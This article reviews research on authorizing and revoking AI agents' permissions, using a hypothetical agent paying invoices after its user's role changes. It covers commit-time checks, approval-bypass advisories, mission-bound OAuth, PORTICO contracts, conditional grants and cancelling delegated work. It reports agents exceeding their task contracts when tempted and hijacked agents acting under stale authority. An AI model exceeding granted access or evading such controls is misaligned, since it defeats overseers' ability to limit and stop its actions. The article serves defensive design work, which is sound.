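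The last of these is closest to Dana's case. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026), OpenClaw didn't check queued actions against the current policy when it delivered them. The batch of payments that Dana's agent scheduled on Monday for 06:00 on Tuesday could go out in the same way. NVD's *CVE-2026-35648*, the US government's entry for the flaw, classes it as a time-of-check to time-of-use error. OpenClaw now checks the policy when it delivers an action, but a smaller gap remains because the receiving machine carries out the action afterwards.

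In the other 12 advisories, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between approval and action. For example, Cursor showed users a command without its arguments, and choosing "Allow Always" for one exact command in OpenClaw also let it run with different arguments. Checking more often would not have helped with any of these, because the approval was still in force each time. The service has to compare the approval with the exact write.

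Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro excluded four others whose classification was debatable. The collection therefore shows that these failures happen in deployed agents, but not how often.

LangChain's approval feature has the same weakness and allowed 28 unauthorized writes in earlier tests. Santos-Grueiro added CommitGate through one of LangChain's documented extension points and repeated the cases, and CommitGate refused all 28. In the runs with the four models other than Qwen, the agent always reread the ticket after the refusal. Those runs then produced 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones. Adding CommitGate took 187 lines of code and didn't change the approval feature.

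In scripted cases run without a model, LangChain alone applied 14 writes, eight of them unauthorized. With the added checks, CommitGate refused six attempts before the tool ran, and the ticket service refused three more. In one of those three, authority was withdrawn after CommitGate's first check, and another had skipped CommitGate.

The policy in these tests was stricter than necessary. It tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to an unrelated field invalidated the approval. That caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models. In a separate test, nine harmless writes all succeeded when the evidence covered only the facts relevant to each write, and all failed when it covered the state of the entire service. If a clerk corrects a supplier's telephone number, Dana's company probably doesn't want the director to approve every invoice again.

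### What it costs

With approvals and records in separate services, a complete write took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. On average, CommitGate took less than a millisecond longer than a simpler program with the same checks and the same kind of reservation. Most of the write time went on issuing and using the reservation, which both programs did, so the difference between them doesn't include the time needed to check across services. Both the full write time and CommitGate's addition to it are negligible for an agent that pays an invoice every two minutes.

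Many agents writing to the same record at once is a bigger problem. When 16 workers each obtained a reservation to change one record, only one write succeeded. It moved the record to a new version, while the other reservations were tied to the old one. Extending the reservations didn't help, because the record would never return to the old version. The other 15 workers had to start again with new evidence.

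When the workers changed different records, whether their writes finished in time depended on the reservation's lifetime. On cloud machines, about 96% of writes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime, and at least 99.69% within 300 milliseconds. On a desktop computer where all 16 workers shared one program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because the program took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it. A company therefore has to measure its own delays before choosing a lifetime. Valid payments fail if the lifetime is too short, but extending it also lets a revoked approval work for longer.

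Santos-Grueiro didn't test the design with services in different regions, under long periods of heavy load or during an outage of the approval service. In an outage, the design refuses writes that it can't justify, so Dana's company would need a plan for urgent payments.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the main safety properties in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. In the model, every write the service makes has a complete, valid justification at that moment. An accepted reservation permits only the write it names, and only once.

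These results hold only under conditions that a company must ensure itself. Every protected write must go through the checking service, and the check and the write must be one step. The policy must include every relevant fact. The systems that issue evidence must issue truthful evidence and never reuse an identifier, and their clocks must stay within the stated error. Some of the proofs show that the model permits an unauthorized write if a write can bypass the service, or if the service acts on an earlier selection after a revocation.

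The proofs also concern a mathematical model, not the Python programs in the experiments, and they leave out recovery after a crash. One of the stronger results is that an accepted justification always has a live grant made at the record's current version. This result doesn't apply to the two prototypes with separate approval services, because they don't meet its condition on how the evidence records that version.

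### The case for ignoring what the model believes

If the payment service checks every payment properly, it seems not to matter whether the model's context still lists Dana as a finance manager. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) go further in *Delegation Without Trust*. They argue that the model is the easiest part of the system to attack, so designers should assume that an attacker controls everything it writes. In their words, "Security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security." A stale role in the context is a milder version of the same problem, and checking each payment at the service covers both.

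Two VotalAI employees compared two ways of passing authority to a second agent that an attacker then takes over. With an ordinary, unrestricted credential, the agent could perform all 8,100 actions in a simulated environment. With a credential limited to its task and checked outside the model, it could perform 1.5 on average. The reduction was largely by design, since the limited credential permitted only the task, and VotalAI sells a product of this kind. Still, the reduction didn't depend on the model's judgement. AWS makes a similar case for its own gateway, which it describes as "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent".

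Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, agree that the model shouldn't enforce its own limits, because a prompt relies on the same fallible reasoning it is meant to restrain. But they don't think an ordinary backend check is enough either, because it establishes what a credential may do, which can be far more than this agent should do for this job. They put a separate layer between the agent and its tools that can block a call, narrow a search or remove fields from the answer. Across 3,621 trials, this layer reduced the share in which protected data leaked or a forbidden write went through from 57.6% to 0.2%. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, although more requests ended in a result that was both useful and safe.

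The argument holds for unauthorized writes, because even a model with accurate context can't respond to a change that happens after its last step. A company that must choose between correcting the model's context and checking authority at the payment service should choose the check, but the context still matters.

### What a check at the write can't reach

A refused payment doesn't take back what the agent revealed on the way to it. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues studied agents that save time by making tool calls they may turn out not to need. As they point out in *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), the company receiving such a call has already logged it by the time the agent changes its plan. They had a model guess something sensitive about the user from the calls an outside service could see. With fixed plans, it was right 44% of the time without the extra calls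 and 97% with them. Deleting the unneeded calls afterwards, or allowing only tools that read, left the figure at 97%. Rewriting the calls before they went out brought it down to 53%. (When a model planned the calls itself, the guesses were right 49% of the time and rewriting cut this to 4%.)

Dana's agent might send a supplier's bank details to an outside verification service before it tries to pay, so the call to that service needs its own authorization at the time the agent makes it. Filtering what the agent reads also has limits. In Millstone and colleagues' trials, four final answers contained a protected value that the agent had reconstructed without ever seeing it.

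The model's beliefs also affect whether the job gets done. When the service checked every write, none of Santos-Grueiro's five models could make an unauthorized change. But in the 42 cases where an authorized way forward existed, GPT found it in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 cases that its provider didn't refuse. If Dana's agent doesn't know about her transfer, it can waste Monday afternoon preparing payments that nobody will accept from it.

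Some writes may never reach the check. If the company's bank also accepts payment files through an older system, and the agent has a shared key to that system, the check at the payment service doesn't cover files sent that way. A tool that runs commands is especially hard to contain, because a developer can't list in advance everything it might write to.

The check enforces only the rules that someone has written down. Shu's mechanism blocked every invalid action its rules covered, but when Shu ran it on a broader set of 2,560 attacks, 25% got through because they broke rules it didn't include. *CONTINUITY* blocked all of them, though its developers had built that set. A reimplementation meant to represent Santos-Grueiro's approach let through 44.5%, but Santos-Grueiro objects that it used a different policy and a different service.

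Dana's payments could fail in this way even if every part of the system worked. Suppose the policy requires a live approval from the director, an unchanged invoice and an exactly matching amount, but has no condition on the role of the person the agent works for. At 11:23 all three requirements are met, so the payment service pays and logs the payment as authorized.

The company has to list Dana's role among the facts that each payment depends on, and name the staff directory as the authoritative source for it. The directory is a separate service, so the payment service can't lock its records. If the directory can issue reservations, the delay is limited to a few seconds, but if it only supports lookups, Dana's role can still change between the lookup and the payment. The payment service could instead keep its own copy of the role and check that within the write, but then the result of the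 check for a payment at 11:23 depends on whether the notice of Dana's transfer has arrived.

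## Proposals to tie permission to the task instead of the session

Dana's payment token can identify her, the agent and the permitted actions, but not the invoice job she started on Monday morning. If the company calls off the job, the token stays the same, and no one can cancel a single record to stop everything being done for that job. Several proposals from June and July 2026 would attach permissions to a job or part of one.

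### What a working session proves

Karl McGuinness, who writes proposals for OAuth, calls the approved task a mission. He compares the mission to a work order and the session to a checkpoint. The harness can use the checkpoint to find where to resume, but it needs the work order to determine whether it may. After a crash, a harness can restore the agent's files, pending steps and unexpired tokens, but this doesn't show that anyone still wants the work done.

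A harness detects restarts, token renewals, retries and moves to another machine because it handles them itself. It can miss a reviewer narrowing the job, a budget running out or a manager withdrawing approval, because these happen outside it. In one of McGuinness's examples, which is close to Dana's case, an agent is reconciling a supplier's invoices when the company suspends the purchasing programme for a legal review. The agent still has its tool connections and its queue of retries, so it may keep posting entries to the general ledger. Nobody's role has changed, so a payment service that checked only the user's role would allow the entries.

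McGuinness argues that a harness is a worse place than a token to keep the authority for a job. When a token expires, the agent has to go back to the server that issued it, but developers build harnesses to keep work going through interruptions.

McGuinness proposes that the harness check the mission before it resumes, retries a step, hands work to another agent or takes an irreversible action. If the service that holds the mission doesn't respond, the agent could rely on a recent response for harmless, reversible work but should stop anything risky. This will sometimes pause an agent that still has permission. He prefers that to an agent that works past the end of its mission and leaves a normal-looking log, because people notice a pause and can adjust the settings.

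### What a mission contains

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, turns the idea into an individual draft for the IETF. Its main example is an agent that reconciles a quarter's invoices and posts adjustments under $500. Setting up a mission takes five steps:

1. The harness sends the authorization server a proposal with a goal in plain language, the services the agent needs and an end date. It can also propose exact permissions.
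2. The server works out which permissions to offer under the company's policy. In the example, these are reading invoices issued that quarter and writing ledger entries of up to $500.
3. A person approves the permissions. The approval screen must show them as well as the goal, because a sensible goal may have produced permissions that are too broad.
4. The server records the mission, with a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the proposal and another of the permissions, so that an auditor can detect later changes to either.
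5. The server issues access tokens that contain some or all of the permissions and a reference to the mission.

The approver can be the user or someone entitled to approve for the user, such as a manager. The draft records only one approver per mission, so a company that requires two approvals has to collect the second separately. A mission's permissions can't grow after approval, so an agent that needs more has to get a new approval.

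The reference in each token consists of the mission's identifier, the server that issued it and the hash of the approved permissions. A service can enforce the permissions from the token alone. If the token includes a limit that the service can't interpret, such as a maximum amount, the service must refuse the request. It can also refuse any token that doesn't refer to a mission, so an agent can't bypass the mission with an ordinary token.

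A mission is active, revoked or expired, and an optional companion draft adds a suspended state. The authorization server may issue or renew tokens only while the mission is active. It checks the state and issues the token in one indivisible step, so it cannot issue a token once the mission has been revoked. Tokens issued before a revocation work until they expire, unless the service receiving them checks with the authorization server each time. The server then reports that the token is no longer active and that the mission has been revoked.

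### Dana's job as a mission

Suppose the harness proposes a mission at 09:00 on Monday to match the backlog of invoices and pay those for 5,000 or less. The mission would end at 09:00 on Wednesday. Dana approves it herself.

The limit of 5,000 applies to each payment. The draft has no limit on the total, so the agent could make any number of payments of that size. An experimental companion draft covers budgets. The company can limit how many times the server issues tokens for the mission, and the draft's example sets this to 200. With five-minute tokens for a single service, 200 tokens would last until 01:40 on Tuesday. The full two days would take 576 tokens, or twice that if the agent used separate tokens for payments and documents, as the draft recommends.

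When Dana's transfer takes effect at 11:22, the mission stays active. The draft requires a way for the user, the approver or an administrator to revoke a mission, but it doesn't require a change of role to end one. The next token renewal succeeds unless the company's own policy adds a role check, because the server checks only that the mission is active. Somebody therefore has to keep the mission current, as with the other records from Monday morning.

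The company gains a single place to stop the job. Each mission's record names the user and the approver, so a script in the personnel system could find Dana's missions and revoke the ones that depend on her finance role. The server would then refuse to renew the invoice job's tokens for any service, while her other agents carried on. The agent could still pay invoices until its current token expired, which is noon if tokens last an hour. The harness would receive only the generic `invalid_grant` error, so the script should also send the harness the reason for the revocation.

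A colleague who takes over the job needs a new mission. A mission's user and approver can't change after approval, so suspending the old mission and resuming it for the colleague would resume payments on Dana's authority.

The same rule prevents anyone from removing a single supplier from an approved mission. If Dana stays in finance but her director stops payments to one supplier, the director would have to revoke the whole mission and have a new one approved, unless the payment service checks a separate list of supplier approvals. One mission per supplier would avoid this, and the draft favours narrow missions, but Dana would then have to approve dozens of them on Monday morning.

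The draft also doesn't check individual payments. McGuinness warns that while a mission is active, the agent is free to use its permissions as long as its token lasts, and that the gap between approval and action remains. He considers this adequate for low-risk work but calls for a second layer of checks on actions with serious consequences. For Dana's payments, that layer could be the commit-time check described earlier, which would require, among other things, that the mission be active.

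### Missions in AAuth

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) defines a new protocol instead of extending OAuth. Each agent signs its requests with its own key, and a "person server" acts for the user. An agent can optionally propose a "mission", which is a description of what it intends to do. The user can question or edit the description, and the person server approves the final text and identifies it by its hash. In Hardt's example, an agent proposes a mission to plan a trip to Japan and requests tools to search the web and book flights and hotels. The approved mission lets the agent search and read without asking but leaves out the booking tools, so the agent must request permission for each booking.

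McGuinness's missions consist of fixed permissions that any service can enforce. In AAuth, the person server instead compares each access request with the mission's description and a log of what the agent has done so far, and it can refer hard cases to a person or another AI. This can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a booking that fits the budget but not the itinerary. However, the quality of each decision depends on the judgement of whoever makes it, and two similar requests may get different answers.

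An AAuth mission is either active or terminated, with no suspended state. The agent can propose that its mission is complete, but Hardt leaves the procedure for revoking a mission to a later specification. Access lasts at most an hour at a time, and there are no refresh tokens. To renew access, the agent goes back first to the service it wants to use and then to the person server, so either can refuse. A terminated mission produces its own error, `mission_terminated`, which requires the agent to stop. Dana's harness could use this error to distinguish the end of the job from an expired token, which it can't do with OAuth's `invalid_grant`.

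McGuinness argued that AAuth didn't define where to keep the authority for a long task. He withdrew the criticism in *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* after Hardt added missions.

### The case against missions

The most detailed criticism of missions in OAuth comes from McGuinness himself and concerns the broader design in his *Mission-Bound OAuth*, an architecture document that preceded the July draft.

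His first objection is that the authorization server becomes too important. It would issue tokens, keep the approvals, track the state of every job and decide whether agents may continue. If it slowed down, every agent would slow down. The team that runs it usually knows little about the events that should end a job, such as a legal review of a supplier. An attacker who took over the server could issue false tokens, reactivate suspended missions, block revocations and quietly widen what agents may do. Dana's company could limit the damage by keeping payment approvals in a separate system that the payment service checks for itself.

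Translating a goal into permissions may be harder than any of the OAuth work. "Schedule a meeting with the engineering team" could mean adding one calendar entry, or reading everyone's calendar, booking a room and sending emails. If a language model does the translation, the same request may produce different permissions on different days, and the person approving them may not understand what they allow. The July draft partly addresses this. If the harness proposes exact permissions and the server only narrows them, the same proposal under the same policy must give the same result, although that result can still be a poor match for the goal.

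Agents also depart from their plans. A three-step job may turn into seven steps, or the agent may find a useful tool that wasn't in the proposal. It then has to stop and ask, and McGuinness expects people to avoid these interruptions by approving more at the start than the job needs. When a job's details aren't known in advance, the draft suggests general limits, such as one customer's records and a maximum amount, instead of a list of individual items. This approach suits Dana's backlog well because the same payment rules apply to every invoice.

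Another worry is that companies will agree on the format of missions but not on what the permissions mean. McGuinness cites XACML, an older standard for access rules that modelled the right things but was too complex for most companies to maintain. The July draft standardizes a few limits, including maximum amounts, and deliberately lets each company decide how to translate goals into permissions.

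McGuinness prefers a separate service for missions, run by people who understand the business. The authorization server would query it before issuing a token, and schedulers and payment systems that don't use OAuth could query it too. McGuinness's *Why a Mission Authority Server* develops this into a server that prepares the approval request, keeps the mission's state and determines which other servers may issue credentials for it. A more suitable team would then do the work, but the new server would be just as attractive to an attacker, and agents would stop if it went down.

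He also takes seriously the simpler option of giving agents no lasting authority and issuing a credential for each step. This would be too slow for Dana's small invoices, but it is close to what her company already does with the large ones, which a person approves one at a time. He concludes that a mission is the right thing to record, though perhaps not in OAuth. He thinks the smallest version, in which the server checks a mission's state before issuing tokens, is worth having now.

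### Permissions that end with a subtask

A mission's permissions normally last until the whole job ends, although the agent may need some of them for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests PORTICO, a finer-grained system for coding agents that sits between the model and its tools. For each task, somebody writes a contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, any extra ones it may request, the events that end those extras, and the actions that are always forbidden.

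When PORTICO grants a request, it creates a handle, a reference that works only for a particular file and action and only during that grant. When the subtask closes, PORTICO removes the handle from the options it shows the model and rejects it if the model tries to use it anyway.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and pass it on to a second file, `src/serialization.py`:

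| What happens | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts | Gives access to the first file, its test and the test command |
| The agent tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because nothing in the contract allows it |
| The agent requests the second file | Grants access and adds handles for the next step |
| The agent reads and edits the second file | Allows both |
| The tests pass | Ends access to the second file but keeps the initial permissions |
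| The agent tries an old handle for the second file | Refuses |
| The agent tries the packaging notes again | Refuses |

The model can't end or extend a grant by declaring that it has finished. PORTICO accepts results only from tests it launched itself, and otherwise relies on trusted events, such as a signal from the software that manages the workflow or an authenticated instruction from a person.

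Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of removing access by comparing PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both systems completed the task. When the agent then tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused every time and the comparison system allowed it every time. In six further cases, the agent tried to write with an old handle, which PORTICO always blocked and the comparison system always allowed. Six tests with a live model, covering files, version control and network access, gave the same result. These tests confirm that the mechanism works, but the researcher arranged for the agent to try the old handle, so the tests don't show how often agents would do so unprompted.

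A separate set of 17 scenarios tempted agents with files and actions outside their task. Agents with full access broke the contract in every run, and those with a fixed list of permitted tools and paths broke it in 82% of runs. Agents under PORTICO didn't break it in any of 85 runs. However, PORTICO enforced the same contract that the researcher used for scoring, which makes this result less impressive. The tests of old write handles used separate scoring rules that PORTICO couldn't read.

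On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 with the fixed list, but they stayed within the contract in all the PORTICO runs and in 92% of the fixed-list runs. Without the option to request more access, agents under PORTICO succeeded in only 21% of runs, so most of PORTICO's usefulness depends on somebody having listed the right extra permissions in advance.

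Closing a grant too early can keep an agent from finishing its task. In a supplementary test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup under PORTICO, and all 42 under a version that never withdrew access. Some contracts ended access before the agent had finished or gave it no way to regain access, and some models didn't ask for access again. Most of the study used one open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. In a check on three tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three under PORTICO, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one. Gemini did no better when grants never ended, so early closure doesn't explain its failures.

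It is less clear whether hiding old permissions from the model adds anything to refusing attempts to use them. In one comparison, a version that left more options visible blocked 84 forbidden attempts, while PORTICO blocked 67. In a smaller comparison, that version blocked 39 and PORTICO blocked 48. Neither version carried out a forbidden action in either comparison.

A contract for Dana's job could let the agent open a supplier's account only while matching that supplier's invoices. At 11:23, the agent would then have access to one supplier's account instead of all of them. The agent would have to request permission to pay each batch, because PORTICO doesn't withdraw initial permissions when a subtask closes. But Dana's transfer wouldn't end the agent's access unless the contract lists it as a closing event or somebody sends an authenticated revocation. If the contract has no condition on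 Dana's role, the agent can request access for the next supplier and get it. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long such contracts take to write or test whether two people would write the same one.

### When the agent itself changes

An agent can become unsuitable for a permission even though the user and the task stay the same. During a long job it may acquire a new tool, save a rule it learned from a document or switch to a different model. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a conditional grant that sets the most the agent may ever do under it and lists the changes to the agent that leave the grant in force. If a change isn't on the list, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next protected action, however small.

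Below the ceiling, the agent's active permissions can shrink at any time but can grow only if specified evidence, such as passing tests, supports it. The monitor allows only those proposed permissions that fall under the ceiling. Only the user can raise the ceiling, by issuing a new grant. The agent often produces the evidence itself, so if good results could raise the ceiling, an agent that attackers had manipulated could help justify its own extra permissions.

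In the safety proof, an action's real effects must fall within what the monitor verified as requested, the request must fall within the active permissions, and those must fall within the ceiling, so the effects can't exceed the ceiling. The proof holds only if every protected action goes through the monitor and the monitor never underestimates what an action will do. A developer who changes how a tool works without notice could break the second condition.

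Zhang and Zhang propose a monitor that would watch for changes including a new model, a new tool, a handoff to another agent, and a move to a more serious phase of the task, such as from testing software to releasing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that attacks on agents succeed more often when stored approvals carry over into a new setting.

In the invoice job, the grant could require a fresh check when the agent changes phase, from matching invoices to paying them. If the company switched the agent to a newer model overnight, the grant could pause until someone had reviewed the switch. Summaries are harder to handle because a two-day job may need many of them, and each one changes text that affects the agent's later payments. The job would hardly progress if every summary suspended the grant, but if none did, a false rule from a supplier's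 document could enter a summary and stay there while the grant remained active.

Dana's transfer changes neither the agent nor the phase of the task. It would suspend the grant only if the company set the monitor to track her role and left role changes off the list of changes that leave the grant in force.

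## Stopping work the agent has already handed on

By 11:30 on Monday, Dana's company has cancelled the tasks her agent started, revoked her tokens and shut down the harness. But at 10:40 the agent had scheduled a batch of payments for 06:00 on Tuesday and asked a second agent to chase missing purchase orders. Other services now hold both jobs and can finish them without the first agent.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an agent's work continues even though every attempt to stop the agent succeeds. The agent has put a message in a durable queue, which keeps messages until a program collects them, and has made a reservation with a provider, such as a hold on money or stock. (In CommitGate, a reservation is instead a permit for a single write.) The operator cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the token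 that started it, and confirms that the process has exited. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still collect it and turn the reservation into a lasting change.

### What each signal leaves open

| Signal | What it proves | What can still happen to Dana's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service received the request or tried to act on it | The second agent carries on with its enquiries |
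| The process exits | One program has ended | The scheduler sends the 06:00 batch |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | A service carries out work it accepted earlier, or another agent uses a token derived from the first |
| One service reports that nothing is pending | That service has no unfinished work in its own records | A message from another service arrives a moment later |

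Reports from several services can each be true and still be misleading when combined. Suppose the scheduler reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the payment service reports an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that message. Anyone relying on the two reports would wrongly conclude that no payments were on their way.

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, termination detection, since 1980. Termination detection checks that every program is idle and no message is in transit. This doesn't establish whether work under Dana's authority has ended, because a timer could still be set for 06:00 while every program is idle, and the second agent could be busy with a job for somebody else.

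### Cancelling is only a request

Even within a single framework, a tool can still take effect after its run is cancelled. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks with small scripted workflows and no model. Khan cancelled each run while a tool was working, then checked whether the tool's effect still occurred after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. This happened in all six frameworks in at least one setup. In the five Python frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, it happened when the tool ran on a separate worker thread. Three of these five stopped the tool if it used Python's asynchronous functions instead, but the sixth framework, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, didn't stop even asynchronous code.

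Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably. A tool that regularly reported its progress to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, while an otherwise identical tool that sent no reports made its change anyway. These tests show that tools can still make changes after a cancellation, but not how often this happens in practice.

Work on another company's server is harder to follow. Under MCP, a server can answer a slow tool call with a task ID, and the client then checks periodically for the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work. The task may still be listed as "working" afterwards, or end as "completed" if the work finished first. The experimental version from November 2025 returned the task's state in reply to a cancellation, as Vaswani (2026) explains in *Handle long-running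 MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*. Since the July 2026 revision, the client has received only an empty acknowledgement.

The specification lets a client stop tracking a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. For payments, Dana's harness should instead save the task ID and keep checking the task until it reaches a final state. The new version has no way to list tasks, so if the harness shuts down without saving the ID, the company can't use the protocol to find the task again. A final state of "cancelled" means only that the work ended before it was complete, so a cancelled batch of ten payments may include six that went out. Once a task's set lifetime has passed, the server may delete it and report that no such task exists, which a script could easily but wrongly treat as proof that nothing ran.

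Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit handles cancellation of ordinary calls similarly. It passes the tool a signal that the tool has to check, and never forces the tool to stop. If the tool finishes anyway, the server withholds the response, so the harness may not receive confirmation that a payment went through.

Suppose Dana's agent delegated work to the second agent through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server that receives a cancellation request will try to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished, or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. The server returns the task's updated state, which is more than MCP now provides, and a client can also list the tasks it is allowed to see.

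That state covers only the task that Dana's agent handed over. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller has no access to its tools, memory or plan. If the second agent has asked a third one for help, Dana's company can't discover this through A2A. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, clients should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, if the agent supports cancellation. An agent that has stopped may therefore look the same from outside as one that is still writing to suppliers.

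The order of revoking the token and cancelling the tasks also matters, because cancelling a task can require permission. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* describes an A2A implementation that, if the deployment uses tokens with limited scopes, accepts a cancellation only from a caller with permission to run agents. If the company revokes the invoice agent's token first, the agent can no longer cancel the work it delegated, but cancelling first would leave the agent able to make payments in the meantime. It is better to revoke the token at once and have an administrator cancel the tasks with a separate credential.

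### Retiring Dana's finance authority

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing that one source of authority, which they call a root, can no longer cause anything new. They aim to prove "root-scoped authorization quiescence", which holds when no listed service will accept another change under the retired root and the company has a record of every change that a service accepted under it during the shutdown.

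The company chooses how broad a root is. If all of Dana's permissions formed one root, her transfer would also stop the work she may still do, so her finance role should be a root of its own. In outline, the protocol then works like this:

1. **Retire the old authority.** A central ledger marks version 1 of Dana's finance authority as retired and raises the version number to 2. In the same indivisible step, it fixes the list of services that work under version 1 could reach and the list of messages already in transit. Raising the number gives nobody any rights under version 2, which would need a new grant.
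2. **Stop new grants.** From that moment, the issuer refuses to issue, delegate, reactivate or widen anything under version 1. Work that already has authorization can still reach a service.
3. **Place a barrier at each service.** When a service learns of the retirement, it records a barrier in its own log and refuses every later request under version 1. The barrier has to cover every way in, including queues, timers and half-prepared payments.
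4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message on the list must have exactly one outcome. Either a listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
5. **Report the result.** Each service signs a statement of what it found, and a verifier combines the statements into a single answer of stopped, not stopped or unknown.

Suppose the ledger retires the authority at 11:22:00 and the payment service sets its barrier four seconds later. A payment accepted at 11:22:02 goes through, and the service must afterwards issue a receipt showing that the payment came before the barrier. A payment at 11:22:06 fails. The service determines this from the order of entries in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the ledger's. The four-second staleness window remains, but the company gets a complete list of the payments accepted during it.

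Messages need individual identifiers because totals can mislead. If one message disappeared and another arrived twice, the numbers sent and received would still match.

The verifier returns "not stopped" if any item is known to be outstanding, even if other information is missing. If no item is known to be outstanding but a statement is missing or contradictory, it returns "unknown". A timeout, a run of failed retries or the agent's claim that it has stopped can't change "unknown" to "stopped".

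A barrier resembles a commit-time check that tests only the version of the authority. If the payment service already checked Dana's current role as it made each payment, it would refuse the 06:00 batch without this protocol. The protocol is more useful when work is spread over several services and the company needs to know when all of it has ended.

The protocol counts a change as made when a service makes its last authorization decision, so the verifier can report "stopped" while consequences are still to come, which a manager would not expect. If the payment service checks authority again at 06:00, the barrier blocks the batch. But if the company's bank accepted the batch at 10:40 and will send the money without another check, the protocol treats the batch as accepted before the barrier. The verifier can then report "stopped" on Monday afternoon although the money leaves on Tuesday morning.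 Someone in finance would have to recall the batch separately, though they would at least know from the bank's receipt that it exists.

### Work that a colleague also authorized

The second agent may be working for more than one person. For example, Dana's agent and a colleague in finance may both have asked it to find the same purchase order. If the company stops all work that came from Dana, the colleague loses a valid enquiry, but if it lets the enquiry continue, the second agent is still acting under authority that Dana no longer has.

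Zhu and Wang propose recording, for each piece of work, every minimal set of authorities that would permit it and which set it is using. For this enquiry the sets are {Dana} and {colleague}, and the one in use is {Dana}. When Dana's authority ends, the service can switch the enquiry to {colleague} in one indivisible step, provided that the colleague's authority is current, the remaining work is the same, and its possible effects don't grow. The service must make a new authorization decision, not just edit the name on the record, and issue a receipt that is valid for one switch. Anything the enquiry has already set off must be part of the same switch or get its own.

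A large payment that requires approval from both people has only one sufficient set, {Dana, colleague}, so it can't continue after Dana's authority ends.

This is more precise than the Coalition for Secure AI's advice that everything downstream of a revoked delegation should lapse, but it requires better records. A company that stored only "the second agent may contact this supplier" would have no record of the colleague's separate grant, as in the two-agent example from ResidualAuth. After the switch, the second agent should send the purchase order to the colleague instead of Dana's session.

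### Seventeen cases and no real providers

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and ran 17 test cases, all with the expected outcome. In the most informative cases, which isolate the effect of the barrier, a separate worker process schedules a change and confirms the scheduling. The test then either retires the authority only, retires it and sets a barrier, or does neither. Next, the test sends a cancellation, which the worker acknowledges before submitting the change anyway.

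| What the test did besides cancelling | Late changes accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 2 |
| Retired the authority, with no barrier | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the authority and set a barrier | 0 of 2 |
| The same, then restarted the system | 0 of 1 |
| The same, with a second process that had loaded the old records | 0 of 1 |

Retiring the authority centrally did not stop a change that the worker had already scheduled; only the barrier did. In other cases, the verifier returned "unknown" when a service provided no usable evidence or had no barrier, and "not stopped" when a message was still in transit. In one case, work switched from one person's authority to another person's current authority. In another, work that needed two authorities was refused when it presented only one.

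A second program, which shares no code with the first, checked the records of all 17 cases and reached the same results. Zhu and Wang then altered such records in 44 ways, for example so that a message appeared to be sent after the retirement. They recomputed the digital fingerprints each time so that a mismatch wouldn't reveal the change, and the second program still rejected all 44 altered versions.

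The tests used no real providers and made no network requests, and each "change" was an entry in a local file. Names such as MCP and A2A in the cases only label types of service. The tests also forced the late change to arrive after the cancellation, so the results don't measure how often this happens. They are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but much weaker evidence that a bank, a scheduler and another company's agent could follow them together.

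### Services missing from the list

The proof that the verifier never wrongly returns "stopped" depends on nine assumptions, and the most demanding is that the list of services is complete. If a listed service doesn't respond, the verifier returns "unknown", which is inconvenient but accurate. A service missing from the list is more dangerous, because the verifier doesn't wait for a statement from it. For example, if nobody had listed the bank's older system for payment files, the company could get "stopped" while files from Dana's agent were waiting there to run.

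Each listed service must also cooperate by setting a barrier that covers every route to a lasting change, finding all work that depends on the old authority, and reporting truthfully. Some services can't do this. For example, a service may offer no way to list or block its pending work. It may have nothing left to do, or it may hold a delayed request that will succeed tomorrow. If the two cases look identical from outside, no verifier can distinguish them, so Zhu and Wang always answer "unknown" for such a service.

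Many agents reached through A2A probably fall into this group today, because the protocol was designed to hide their internal workings. To get a better answer, Dana's company would need more than MCP's acknowledgement or A2A's cancelled state. The second agent's operator would have to provide proof that the task had ended or that a barrier had refused it, along with a list of everything the agent had passed on.

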